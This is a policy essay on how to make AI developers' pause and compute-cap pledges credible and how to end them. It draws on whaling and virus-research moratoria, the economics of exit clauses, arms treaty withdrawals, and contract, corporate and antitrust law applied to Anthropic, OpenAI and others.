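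The demand for inspections was reasonable, since Soviet whalers had falsified their catch records for decades. But members who opposed all whaling had little reason to help finish the scheme, and the voting rule let a minority keep the ban, since 16 members in a vote of 60 could block any change. The ban may well have been good for whales, but it failed as a temporary measure pending better science, because one of the main reasons for it, opposition to all whaling, did not depend on the science. The Statement on Superintelligence could have the same problem, since some of its signatories would oppose superintelligence even if it were safe.

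### The pause on virus research

The American government's pause on certain virus experiments ended much more easily. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop funding new research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible among mammals. The pause would last until the government completed a broad review and adopted a new policy on such work. It initially affected 21 projects, but officials later let 10 continue.

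The funding pause could be lifted without a vote. An advisory board studied the risks and benefits and reported in 2016. In January 2017, the White House described the kind of review process that would allow a department to resume funding. The health department adopted one on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day. Under the new framework, a department committee had to examine proposals for research likely to create enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

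The government had met its condition by adopting a policy, without having to show that the policy would work. In the following years the committee examined only a handful of projects, because it saw only those that the funding agencies referred to it. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework did not make clear enough which experiments the agencies should refer. This shows that the pause had ended before anyone had checked whether the referral system worked, though it does not show that the agencies funded a dangerous project without review.

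On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded research of this kind, which the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research". He also ordered an end to such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The domestic suspension was to last at least until the White House science office replaced the existing policy, which the order gave it 120 days to do. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order didn't specify what would happen if the deadline was missed, so the suspension continued. The condition was again the adoption of a policy, but this time the delay kept the research on hold.

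### Drafting against both failures

The whaling ban stayed in place because members could add requirements for lifting it and a minority could block the decision to lift it. An AI pledge can guard against this with a closed list of conditions, and adding one would need the same majority that adopted the pledge. Choosing who decides whether the conditions are met is a separate problem, but any decider could prolong the halt by not ruling. The pledge can therefore require the decider to rule within, say, 90 days of receiving the evidence and to state which condition remains unmet.

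The voting rule could also change so that, once the decider has certified the evidence, the cap rises unless a majority of the parties vote to keep it. In a body of 60 members that all voted, opponents of a higher cap would need 31 votes to block it, compared with 16 under the whaling rule. This rule would make a wrongly certified safeguard more dangerous, so it suits small increases better than removing the cap.

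The virus pause calls for a different remedy, which is to require a result instead of a document. If the condition is "The developer has adopted a monitoring framework", a company can meet it by writing one in a week. A better condition would be that outside testers have attacked the monitoring for three months, in settings close to real use, and have failed to get a stated list of harmful actions past it. In the jailbreak trial that Finke describes, a public test of only five days would have exposed the weakness. The increase can also be provisional, so the cap returns to its old level if the safeguard later fails. The developer would then have to stop using any model it had trained above the old cap, since lowering the cap would not undo the training.

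These remedies can work against each other. A closed list protects developers from endless new demands, but it excludes dangers that nobody foresaw. A reopening condition can address this by letting the parties reconsider the list when someone presents evidence of a new danger, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to add a requirement. Tests of results are harder to pass than paperwork requirements, and researchers may find that no one can pass them. The pledge would then become permanent without anyone having chosen that. The parties can avoid this by setting a date, perhaps five years away, by which they must decide openly whether to keep the condition, replace it or make the cap permanent. The cap would remain in force until they decide.

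## Whether an exit clause weakens a commitment

Developers and states will hesitate to accept a condition that may be impossible to meet if they have no lawful way to leave. An exit clause lets them leave, usually in return for notice, reasons or a payment. Opponents argue that a party will leave as soon as the pledge becomes a burden, which is when the others most need it to stay. Supporters reply that a party that can leave will accept a stricter rule and follow it nearly all the time. Either side can be right, depending largely on how difficult it is to leave.

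Research on currencies gives some support to the argument for exit clauses. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the more strongly a government commits to an exchange rate rule, the greater the penalty for breaking it, so policymakers often avoid strong commitments. A pledge with no exit clause may likewise attract few AI developers.

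### An exit cost that separates emergencies from ordinary years

In an invented example, a party that leaves a pledge for a year gains 2 in an ordinary year and 10 in an emergency. Its departure harms the others by 8 in both cases. Leaving therefore produces a net loss of 6 in an ordinary year and a net gain of 2 in an emergency.

With an exit penalty of 5, the party would leave only in emergencies, when leaving gains it 10, and not in ordinary years, when it gains 2. Nobody else has to judge whether the emergency is real. Any penalty between 2 and 10 would have the same effect. Below that range the party would leave every year, and above it the party would never leave.

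Suppose that one year in ten brings an emergency. Without an exit, the party gives up gains averaging 2.8 a year under the pledge. If it can exit at a loss of 5, the average falls to 2.3, because it keeps half of its gain in an emergency. If the pledge is worth 2.5 a year to the party, perhaps because the others are also holding back, it will sign only the version with the exit. The others then suffer the harm of 8 one year in ten, rather than every year as they would if the party refused to sign. But if the party would have signed without the exit, the clause only adds departures.

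The result also depends on who receives the 5. If the party pays it to the others, the emergency exit still produces a net gain of 2 for everyone together. If nobody benefits from it, for example because it takes the form of a long and pointless procedure, the same exit produces a net loss of 3.

The range of suitable exit costs shrinks if leaving becomes more attractive in ordinary years, or if the pledge's drafters are unsure of the gains.

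| Gain in an ordinary year | Gain in an emergency | Accuracy of the estimates | Costs that confine exit to emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Exact | 2 to 10 |
| 7 | 10 | Exact | 7 to 10 |
| 2 | 10 | Within 2 | 4 to 8 |
| 7 | 10 | Within 2 | None |

In the last row, the ordinary gain could be as high as 9 and the emergency gain as low as 8. A penalty high enough to prevent every ordinary departure might then prevent an emergency one too.

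The drafters could avoid estimating the gains by requiring a party that leaves to pay the people harmed a cost equal to the harm, which is 8. The party would then leave only if it gained more than the others lost. Contract lawyers call this an efficient breach. This approach would be difficult to apply to advanced AI, because people disagree most about the size of the harm, and many of those at risk would not be parties to the pledge.

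### An exit that nobody has to use

A 1992 model of monetary policy shows how an exit clause can change a party's obligations even if the party never uses it. The government in the model wants to promise low inflation but will later be tempted to break its word, a problem known as time inconsistency. It therefore appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The banker keeps inflation low but does too little to help the economy after a severe shock. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using that power would do it some harm.

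Suppose that dismissing the banker would cause the government a loss of 5. In an ordinary year, the government would gain only 2 from replacing the banker's policy with its own, so it leaves the banker alone. After a severe shock, it would gain 12. The banker foresees dismissal and moves towards the government's preferred policy until the government would gain no more than 5 from replacing what remains. The banker keeps the job, and the government gets much of what it wanted without the loss that dismissal would cause.

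A panel overseeing a compute cap might behave the same way. If a developer had a good reason to leave and could bear the consequences, the panel would probably relax the cap to keep it. The number of departures would then be a poor measure of how much the exit clause had weakened the cap. If leaving did the developer little harm, it could also win concessions in ordinary years just by threatening to go.

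Expectations can upset this arrangement. The political penalty for devaluing may normally be enough to stop a government from abandoning a fixed exchange rate. But if investors expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates, which makes the rate harder to keep fixed. The government may then devalue only because investors expected it to. Similarly, if rivals expect the leading developer to abandon a cap, they could prepare their own training runs, which would give the leader more to lose by keeping to it. A penalty of 5 for leaving would outweigh an ordinary gain of 2, but would be too small if the rivals' preparations raised that gain to 6.

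### Paying to leave and then coming back

Some agreements include what trade negotiators call an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations for a time and then return. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, an unforeseen shock changes how hard domestic firms press for protection, and neither government knows how much pressure the other is under. Each can then keep the agreement, raise its barriers and pay a penalty, or raise them without paying. If one government raises barriers without paying, the other stops cooperating for good.

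If the penalty for using the escape clause is too low, governments will use the clause all the time. The penalty must also be smaller than the future value of the agreement, which a government loses if it cheats, or governments will cheat instead. They get the benefit of higher barriers either way, so the size of that benefit doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose a government values the agreement's future at 6 and the penalty for using the escape clause is 4. The government complies whenever raising its barriers would gain it less than 4. If the gain is larger, even 50, it pays the penalty and returns to the agreement in the next period. If the penalty is 7 instead, the government complies when the gain is 5, where before it would have used the escape clause. But when the gain is 50, it cheats and gives up the agreement, because it would rather lose 6 than pay 7. The higher penalty therefore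 prevents some temporary departures but causes a permanent one.

This arrangement doesn't need an enforcer because, in the model, a government pays voluntarily to preserve its standing, and the trade institution only has to tell the others whether it paid. Rosendorff and Milner also expect an escape clause to make agreement easier to reach, since neither side has to accept the initial division of the gains permanently.

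Two features of advanced AI make the model harder to apply. Some developers may believe that whoever gets far enough ahead will stay ahead. Future cooperation is worth little to them, so any penalty they would accept might be too small to deter them. Training an AI model is also hard to undo. A government can repeal a tariff, but a developer that exceeds a cap for a year still has the AI model afterward. To return fully to its pledge, it would have to delete that model, and its staff would still remember what they had learned.

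Arms treaties seem to reflect this second difficulty. Rosendorff and Milner find no provision for temporary suspension in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons or the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though some allow a state to withdraw after notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer domestic surprises over arms than over trade. The difficulty of undoing a departure seems at least as good an explanation, since a state that has tested a forbidden weapon keeps what it learned.

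### When there is a cheaper way out

The history of trade agreements fits the prediction that parties use burdensome exits less often. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty before 1995, a country that used the escape clause had to prove serious injury to an industry and either compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation. According to Rosendorff and Milner, countries used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but had used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. Antidumping rules allow duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation.

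The comparison is imperfect because the two provisions cover different complaints. But governments also avoided retaliation by pressing exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily". When negotiators revised the rules in the 1990s, they banned these voluntary limits and made the escape clause easier to use by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years after a country invoked it. They evidently thought the threat of retaliation had driven countries to worse alternatives.

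A developer facing a large exit payment would look for alternatives to paying it. Anthropic, for example, can postpone its duty to delay by redefining "highly capable" models. If leaving a pledge costs $500 million but rewriting its definitions costs nothing, the developer will presumably rewrite them. The exit payment therefore has to apply also to any amendment that removes the main obligation and to work the developer hands to an affiliate.

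Exit can also be too hard. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism limited movements between its members' currencies, and members made adjustments increasingly difficult as they moved towards monetary union. Britain and Italy left in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner see this episode as an example of rigidity causing instability, though high German interest rates after reunification had also strained the system.

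### A limit with free choice inside it

A commitment can also leave room for unforeseen needs by setting an outer limit and letting the party do as it likes within it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this for a person who knows that he will be tempted to spend too much, but who may also have a good reason to spend more that nobody else can check. They find that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving and, under a condition on how his needs vary, consists only of that minimum. The same mathematics applies to a government that likes public spending more than its citizens do, for which the best rule is a spending cap.

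A compute cap resembles the spending cap. In a made-up example, the need for large training runs varies each year between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this year's need, and it values compute 25% more than the public does. So when the need is 1.0, the developer wants as much compute as the public would choose if the need were 1.25.

The best cap is the amount the public would choose for the average need in the years when the cap binds. Here it binds when the need is between 1.0 and 1.5, so the average is 1.25, which is also the level at which a developer with a need of 1.0 first reaches the cap. In milder years the developer uses somewhat more compute than the public would like, but the public accepts this because the developer knows things the public doesn't. The table shows what happens as the developer's bias grows.

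| How much more the developer values compute | Years in which it chooses freely | Need for which the public sets the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Half | 1.25 |
| 50% | A quarter | 1.125 |
| 100% | None | 1.0 |

When the developer values compute twice as much as the public does, it wants more than the cap every year. The public then can't infer from the developer's choice how much compute is needed, so it does best to set one fixed amount.

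The condition for a simple cap is that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises to the point where the cap starts to bind. θ is the need, F(θ) is the share of years in which the need is no higher than θ, f(θ) measures how common needs near θ are, and β is the public's valuation divided by the developer's, or 0.8 in the first row. The condition fails if higher needs become rare too quickly. For example, if most years call for small runs and a few for very large ones, it may be better to forbid some sizes in between, because the developer would mostly choose them when a smaller run would do.

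Neither rule has an exit. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add one by allowing outsiders to check the facts at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The developer may do anything below the limit, or it may ask for a check and receive the efficient amount if its need is great enough. If the cost is higher, it may be better to require checks only for medium-sized requests.

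A penalty can help deter unjustified exits when nobody can check whether an exit is justified. Banks charge customers who withdraw money early from a fixed-term deposit, and many customers pay the charge. Ambrus and Egorov report evidence that a sudden need for cash is a major reason. They also show that the best contract can include such a penalty, even though the penalty looks wasteful when the customer signs.

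Both approaches assume that the party can't create its own emergency. In *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, Buzard finds that an ordinary escape clause stops working if lobbies use it to seek favours. A government then can't distinguish a real shock from pressure that the clause has encouraged. She thinks this may explain why the World Trade Organization ties its safeguards to measurable economic indicators. A developer could likewise spend heavily on chips and then cite the resulting financial strain to justify leaving. An AI pledge would work better if it allowed exit for events outside the developer's control, such as a rival developing a larger model.

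### When a new model is worth a great deal

An exit payment works best when a developer would usually gain little by leaving the commitment but would occasionally gain a lot. If every new model is expected to bring enormous revenue or a decisive lead, the developer would gain a lot by leaving in most years. As in the last row of the first table, no payment would then reliably separate emergencies from ordinary ambition.

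The size of the gain may also be a poor guide to whether the developer should leave the commitment. Suppose a more capable model would help hospitals resist a wave of cyberattacks, but the hospitals can pay little for it. The developer has a good reason to exceed the cap but little to gain. If the model would instead earn a fortune from advertising, the developer has a much weaker reason to exceed the cap. A high exit cost would block the hospital model and might still allow the advertising one.

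A fixed payment also deters less over time. A payment of $500 million could look prohibitive when a developer signs and trivial two years later, if the expected profit from a model has grown tenfold. The parties could set the payment as a share of the developer's revenue, but most of the gain from a new model would come after the developer had paid.

A notice period is a weak deterrent to leaving a commitment, even though the developer's loss from waiting grows with the value of the model. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month for the 12 months before rivals caught up. If the developer has to wait four months while rivals keep working, it loses $4 billion but still earns $8 billion. If the model is twice as valuable, both figures double and the developer still leaves. The wait removes the whole gain only if the lead would have lasted four months or less. In a real emergency, four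 months could also be much too long to wait.

Notice is useful mainly as a warning, because it gives the other parties time to negotiate, prepare their own safeguards or ask a government to intervene. A pledge that relies on notice should say what the other parties may do during the notice period. For emergencies, it could allow a faster exit after someone outside the company has checked the facts.

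### How often states leave treaties

Treaties provide the largest body of evidence on exit clauses, and states do use them. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals since 1945 across some 5,400 multilateral treaties, or roughly one for every three or four treaties over about 60 years. Because many of these treaties have dozens of parties, the chance that a particular state will leave a particular treaty in any one year is very small.

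States also seem to choose exit terms with some care. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in 2001 that governments limit an agreement's duration when they don't know how its benefits will be divided, so that they can learn and then renegotiate. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. Agreements made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a fixed duration. This supports the idea that flexibility helps states commit when the results are hard to predict, which is also true of AI.

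Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI treaty. That is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

These figures don't show that exit clauses make treaties more durable. States tend to join treaties they expect to keep. A treaty that nobody leaves may require very little of its members, or the members may have relaxed its rules whenever someone threatened to leave, as the central banker did. A fair test would compare similar states under similar obligations, some with an exit clause and some without. Few such comparisons exist, because negotiators add exit clauses where they expect trouble.

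### Three withdrawals

Three withdrawals from arms treaties show how notice works when the stakes are high. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five powers. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985.

| | Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | United States, ABM Treaty | North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
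|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons required | None | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests |
| Notice required | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | Six months | Three months |
| Notice given | 29 December 1934 | 13 December 2001 | 12 March 1993, suspended on 11 June 1993 and revived on 10 January 2003 |
| Exit took effect | 31 December 1936, for all parties | 13 June 2002 | 11 January 2003, according to North Korea |
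| What the state did next | Began building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 | Began building missile defences in Alaska two days later | Tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 |

Japan and the United States gave the full notice, but neither changed its mind during the notice period. Japan used the time to prepare, as its designers had started work on the *Yamato* in 1934. The United States cited the threat of attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states as its reason for leaving. It faced only modest consequences. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after the withdrawal took effect, announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force.

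North Korea exploited a gap in the notice rule. In 1993 it suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it revived the withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many states don't accept that it left lawfully, and Finke notes that the United States still considers it in violation of the treaty. An AI pledge could close this gap by requiring a party that suspends its notice to start the period again from the first day.

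These cases show that a duty to wait or give reasons won't stop a determined state from leaving, but not that the exit clauses caused the departures. Without an exit, Japan might have stayed, built the same ships in secret or refused to sign in 1922. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington treaty as one reason to omit a withdrawal clause where no outside state could catch up. But any party could end that treaty after its initial term without giving a reason, so its success is weak evidence for a treaty with no exit.

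Japan's departure also led Britain, France and the United States to sign a treaty whose limits they could relax without leaving it. The treaty, signed in March 1936, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. If Japan had not accepted the gun limit by April 1937, the parties could use 16-inch guns, and they could also exceed the tonnage limit if an outsider did. Japan refused, and in June 1938 the parties raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. A compute cap could likewise rise far enough to match an outsider's model while the parties' other duties, such as testing, remained in force. But the parties would need good information about the outsider. Japan kept secret the size of the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, well over the new limit.

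## Irrevocable promises in contract and company law

A developer that expects to be tempted to break a pledge later may want to make it irrevocable, so that rivals and the public can rely on it. Private law offers few ways to do this. The developer can give someone a legal right to enforce the pledge, but that person can usually waive the right, and courts in several countries will release a party from a promise that has no end.

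### A pledge addressed to the public

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its CEO, Amodei, promised that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic later trained a model without that confidence, a member of the public could not sue it for breach of contract, because the public gave Anthropic nothing in return for the promise. In the common law of England and the United States, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives consideration, something in return such as money, work or another promise.

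The wording is another obstacle. Courts call a promise illusory if the person or company making it can choose whether to perform. Amodei's promise comes close to this, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is necessary. A pledge in a policy that the company's board may amend at any time has the same defect.

A public promise can still become a contract if the promisor asks for something in return. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the company advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its device as directed. Louisa Carlill used it and fell ill, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. A developer could likewise promise that, if it breaks its compute cap, it will pay $1 million to every researcher who joins and stays for two years. It could withdraw the offer from people who had not yet joined, but not from those already working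 towards the two years.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration because someone relied on it. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, the maker must have had reason to expect that reliance, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The doctrine may not help people who say they took jobs at Anthropic because of its old commitment to pause. In 1993 a Michigan judge ordered General Motors to keep making cars at its Willow Run plant because the company had talked about jobs there while seeking tax relief from the township of Ypsilanti. An appeal court reversed him within months, treating the company's statements as the usual hopes and exaggerations of a business making such a request. Anthropic's former recruits would have a clearer promise to cite, but its published text let the board change it. Even if they won, a court could limit their compensation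 to what they had lost by taking the job, and would be unlikely to order a pause.

### Deceiving customers and investors

A company that isn't legally bound to keep a promise may still be liable for having made it dishonestly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it. A company that honestly changes its mind usually hasn't deceived anyone, as long as it stops advertising the old promise.

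The agency has been stricter when a company applied a new policy to people who had dealt with it under the old one. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to share it. The company had rewritten its privacy policy, then applied the change to information it had collected earlier. It settled. By analogy, a developer could drop a pledge for its future models, but it would face more legal risk if it had used the pledge to sell long subscriptions. California's SB 53 adds a narrower rule for AI, which forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their safety frameworks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

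Investors have stronger remedies than customers, and Anthropic now has many investors. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its November listing. American securities law lets people who buy shares in such an offering sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies therefore have good reason to promise little in those documents.

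On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company decides case by case whether to develop or release a model. A team first analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic "may" then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will otherwise slow down only if the industry does. Amodei made a much firmer promise on the day of the listing.

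The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic's public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another warning: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Anthropic also concedes that new models may arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Investors who lose money will therefore find it hard to claim surprise, whether the loss came because Anthropic paused or because it did not. Before the filing became public, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, said that adequate disclosure would limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press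 pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

Anthropic has given its suppliers the kind of binding promise that the public lacks. It has agreed to pay $475 billion for computing capacity over the next decade and cannot cancel most of it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If it paid in equal instalments, it would owe nearly $12 billion for computing during a 90-day pause in training. It could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, and Mowshowitz notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford such a pause. Sharma wants boards to ask their finance chiefs for this calculation before each launch.

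### Contracts and the people who can cancel them

A developer that wants its commitment to be enforceable in court needs a contract with a specific party. For example, it might promise a safety foundation not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the foundation might promise in return to fund some of the developer's safety research.

Without a return promise or payment, the developer could offer very little that is legally binding. Someone who promises to hold an offer open may generally withdraw it before anyone accepts, unless somebody paid for the promise. American sales law makes an exception for "firm offers": a merchant who signs an assurance that an offer to buy or sell goods will stay open must keep it open for the stated time, up to three months. The exception would not cover a pledge about training, because such a pledge is not an offer to buy or sell goods.

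Judges are also reluctant to find that anyone has agreed to something for ever. In 1929 an English waterworks company promised to supply a hospital "at all times hereafter", partly free and partly at a fixed price. By the 1970s inflation had made the price absurdly low, and in 1978 the Court of Appeal let the company end the agreement with six months' notice. Many American courts also let either party end a contract of indefinite length, often on reasonable notice. The developer and the foundation would do better to have their contract end on a named date, such as 31 December 2036, or after a named event, such as three named institutes certifying that the monitoring works.

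A contract clause that says "No one may ever amend this contract" does not stop the parties from amending it, because they can make another contract that cancels the first. As the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." New York has since passed a statute that generally upholds clauses requiring changes to be in writing, though a party that has acted on an oral change can sometimes still rely on it.

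The UK Supreme Court took a stricter view of such clauses in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). A tenant of serviced offices was behind on its payments and said that an employee of the landlord had agreed by telephone to a new schedule. The contract required any variation to be in writing and signed, and the court enforced that requirement. Under this decision, an informal telephone call would not be enough to change a developer's pledge with such a clause, but the developer and the foundation could still cancel the pledge by signing an agreement to do so. No court in either country has suggested that a clause could prevent this.

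The pledge therefore depends on the foundation's willingness to hold the developer to it. If the foundation's directors come to rely on the developer's donations, they may agree to cancel the pledge.

A commitment is harder to change if it gives rights to outsiders. A contract can benefit a third party, such as a group of hospitals that fear AI-assisted cyberattacks. In the United States, the signatories can normally change the terms until the hospitals have reasonably relied on them, sued to enforce them or accepted them at a signatory's request. After that, the hospitals' rights have "vested" and the signatories need their consent. The contract can also make the rights unchangeable from the start. English law has similar rules under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, though the signatories may reserve a power to cancel. Third parties get these rights only if they are identifiable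 and the contract was meant to benefit them, so a pledge for the good of humanity would probably give nobody a right to sue.

If the developer broke such a contract, the hospitals would struggle to prove how much money they had lost, so an injunction would be more useful. Courts dislike ordering people to perform complicated work, but they can order someone to keep a promise not to do something. In 1852 an English court barred the singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival theatre, although it could not make her sing where she had promised to. An injunction therefore suits a promise not to train a model better than a promise to do good safety research.

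### Two continental approaches

Since 2016, article 1210 of the French Civil Code has prohibited perpetual commitments. A contract containing one remains valid, but either party may end it with notice, as with a contract of indefinite length. A ten-year pledge is not perpetual, so the developer would have to keep it for the full term, subject to a separate rule on unforeseeable hardship.

Under section 313 of the German Civil Code (BGB), a party can ask for a contract to be adjusted if the circumstances behind it have changed so seriously that the parties would have agreed on different terms had they foreseen the change, and if holding that party to the original terms would be unreasonable. If no adjustment would work, the party can withdraw from the contract. Section 314 lets either party end a continuing contract immediately for good cause, and the parties cannot waive this right in advance.

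German law in effect adds a reopening condition to every long contract, but the parties can narrow it through careful drafting. Suppose a developer makes a ten-year pledge and a rival trains a far larger model in the third year. A German court would ask who had agreed to bear that risk. If the pledge had no term about rivals, the developer might win an adjustment. The developer would have a much weaker case if the pledge included the clause "This cap applies even if competitors exceed it".

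### What directors may not sign away

Most leading American developers are companies. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, makes a company's directors responsible for managing it. They owe the company and its stockholders a duty to use their judgement, and they cannot promise in advance to stop using it.

Three takeover cases limited how far directors can bind themselves or their successors. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), Paramount's directors had agreed with one buyer not to negotiate freely with others, and cited the agreement when QVC offered more. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a contract was unenforceable to the extent that it required directors to breach their duties. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the court struck down a rule that would have stopped a newly elected board from removing a takeover defence during its first six months, because only the company's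 charter could limit a board's basic powers. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), it voted three to two against enforcing a merger agreement because the directors had made the merger certain to go through, with no way out if a better offer came.

A developer's board could cite these cases to escape a pause pledge, arguing that circumstances had changed and that its duty now required it to train models. But courts routinely enforce ten-year supply contracts, which also limit what later boards can do. Much depends on whether a court would see the pledge as an ordinary bargain or as a surrender of the board's central function. A cap on one product line would look like a bargain, but a total halt would be harder to defend at a company that does little except build frontier models.

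In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same principle to the investment bank Moelis & Company. Before its listing, the bank had agreed to get its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decision. The court held most of the agreement invalid because it left the board unable to manage the company. Lawyers had written many similar agreements, and within months the legislature passed section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. It lets a company promise by contract with current or prospective stockholders that it will not take stated actions, or will take them only with someone's consent. The old rule still governed pending cases, and in July 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down similar terms at the software company N-able. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling, but only because the stockholder had sued too late.

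Under the new section, a developer could sell one share to a safety foundation and give it a veto over training runs above a cap. The directors would keep their duties, so a court might still refuse to enforce the veto if using it would seriously harm the company. The foundation and the board could also end the agreement together.

A clause in the charter would last longer. Delaware allows a charter to limit the board's powers and to require, say, 90% of the votes to change a clause. Repealing that requirement then takes the same 90%, so the clause is entrenched in the full sense without an outside party. The drafters would also have to apply the 90% rule to mergers and to reincorporation in another state, or a bare majority could escape the clause by reorganising the company.

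### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose stated in the charter. This duty protects a board that pauses, because a stockholder who complains about lost profit has to show more than the loss.

The duty to balance three interests does little to make a board pause, because directors who weigh those interests honestly and still decide to train have met it. People harmed by the decision cannot sue over a failure to balance, but stockholders can if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have been enough, which an ordinary investment fund could easily buy.

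A public benefit corporation can also change its purpose or give up its status by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter requires more. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 founding document referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless, but it shows that the company could alter its purpose.

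### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI has accepted stronger duties than public benefit status alone would impose. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to object in return for undertakings from OpenAI, which makes those undertakings more than bare promises like those in a blog post.

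On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but not sit on its board. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who were not also directors of the corporation. OpenAI also promised California that it would stay in the state.

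Most of OpenAI's undertakings are standing governance rules rather than promises for a fixed term. The company must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. This gives her time to object or sue, but the changes do not require her consent. Ordinary citizens generally cannot enforce a charity's duties, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both are elected, and a successor could lose interest or agree to weaker terms.

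The undertakings specify who may stop a release and which considerations count. They do not require anyone to stop a release when a model reaches a particular capability, and a committee that never used its power would not have breached them.

### Why a joint pause may break antitrust law

A developer would more readily accept a binding pause if its rivals accepted the same one, but an agreement between competitors to pause may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreement without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

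Agreements to restrict output usually fall under the per se rule, because competitors who make less can charge more. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a joint pause could look like such an agreement, since the developers would curtail research and supply fewer models. He compares four designs from a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

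| Design | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any party's model fails a test | Considerable, because competitors have agreed to limit output |
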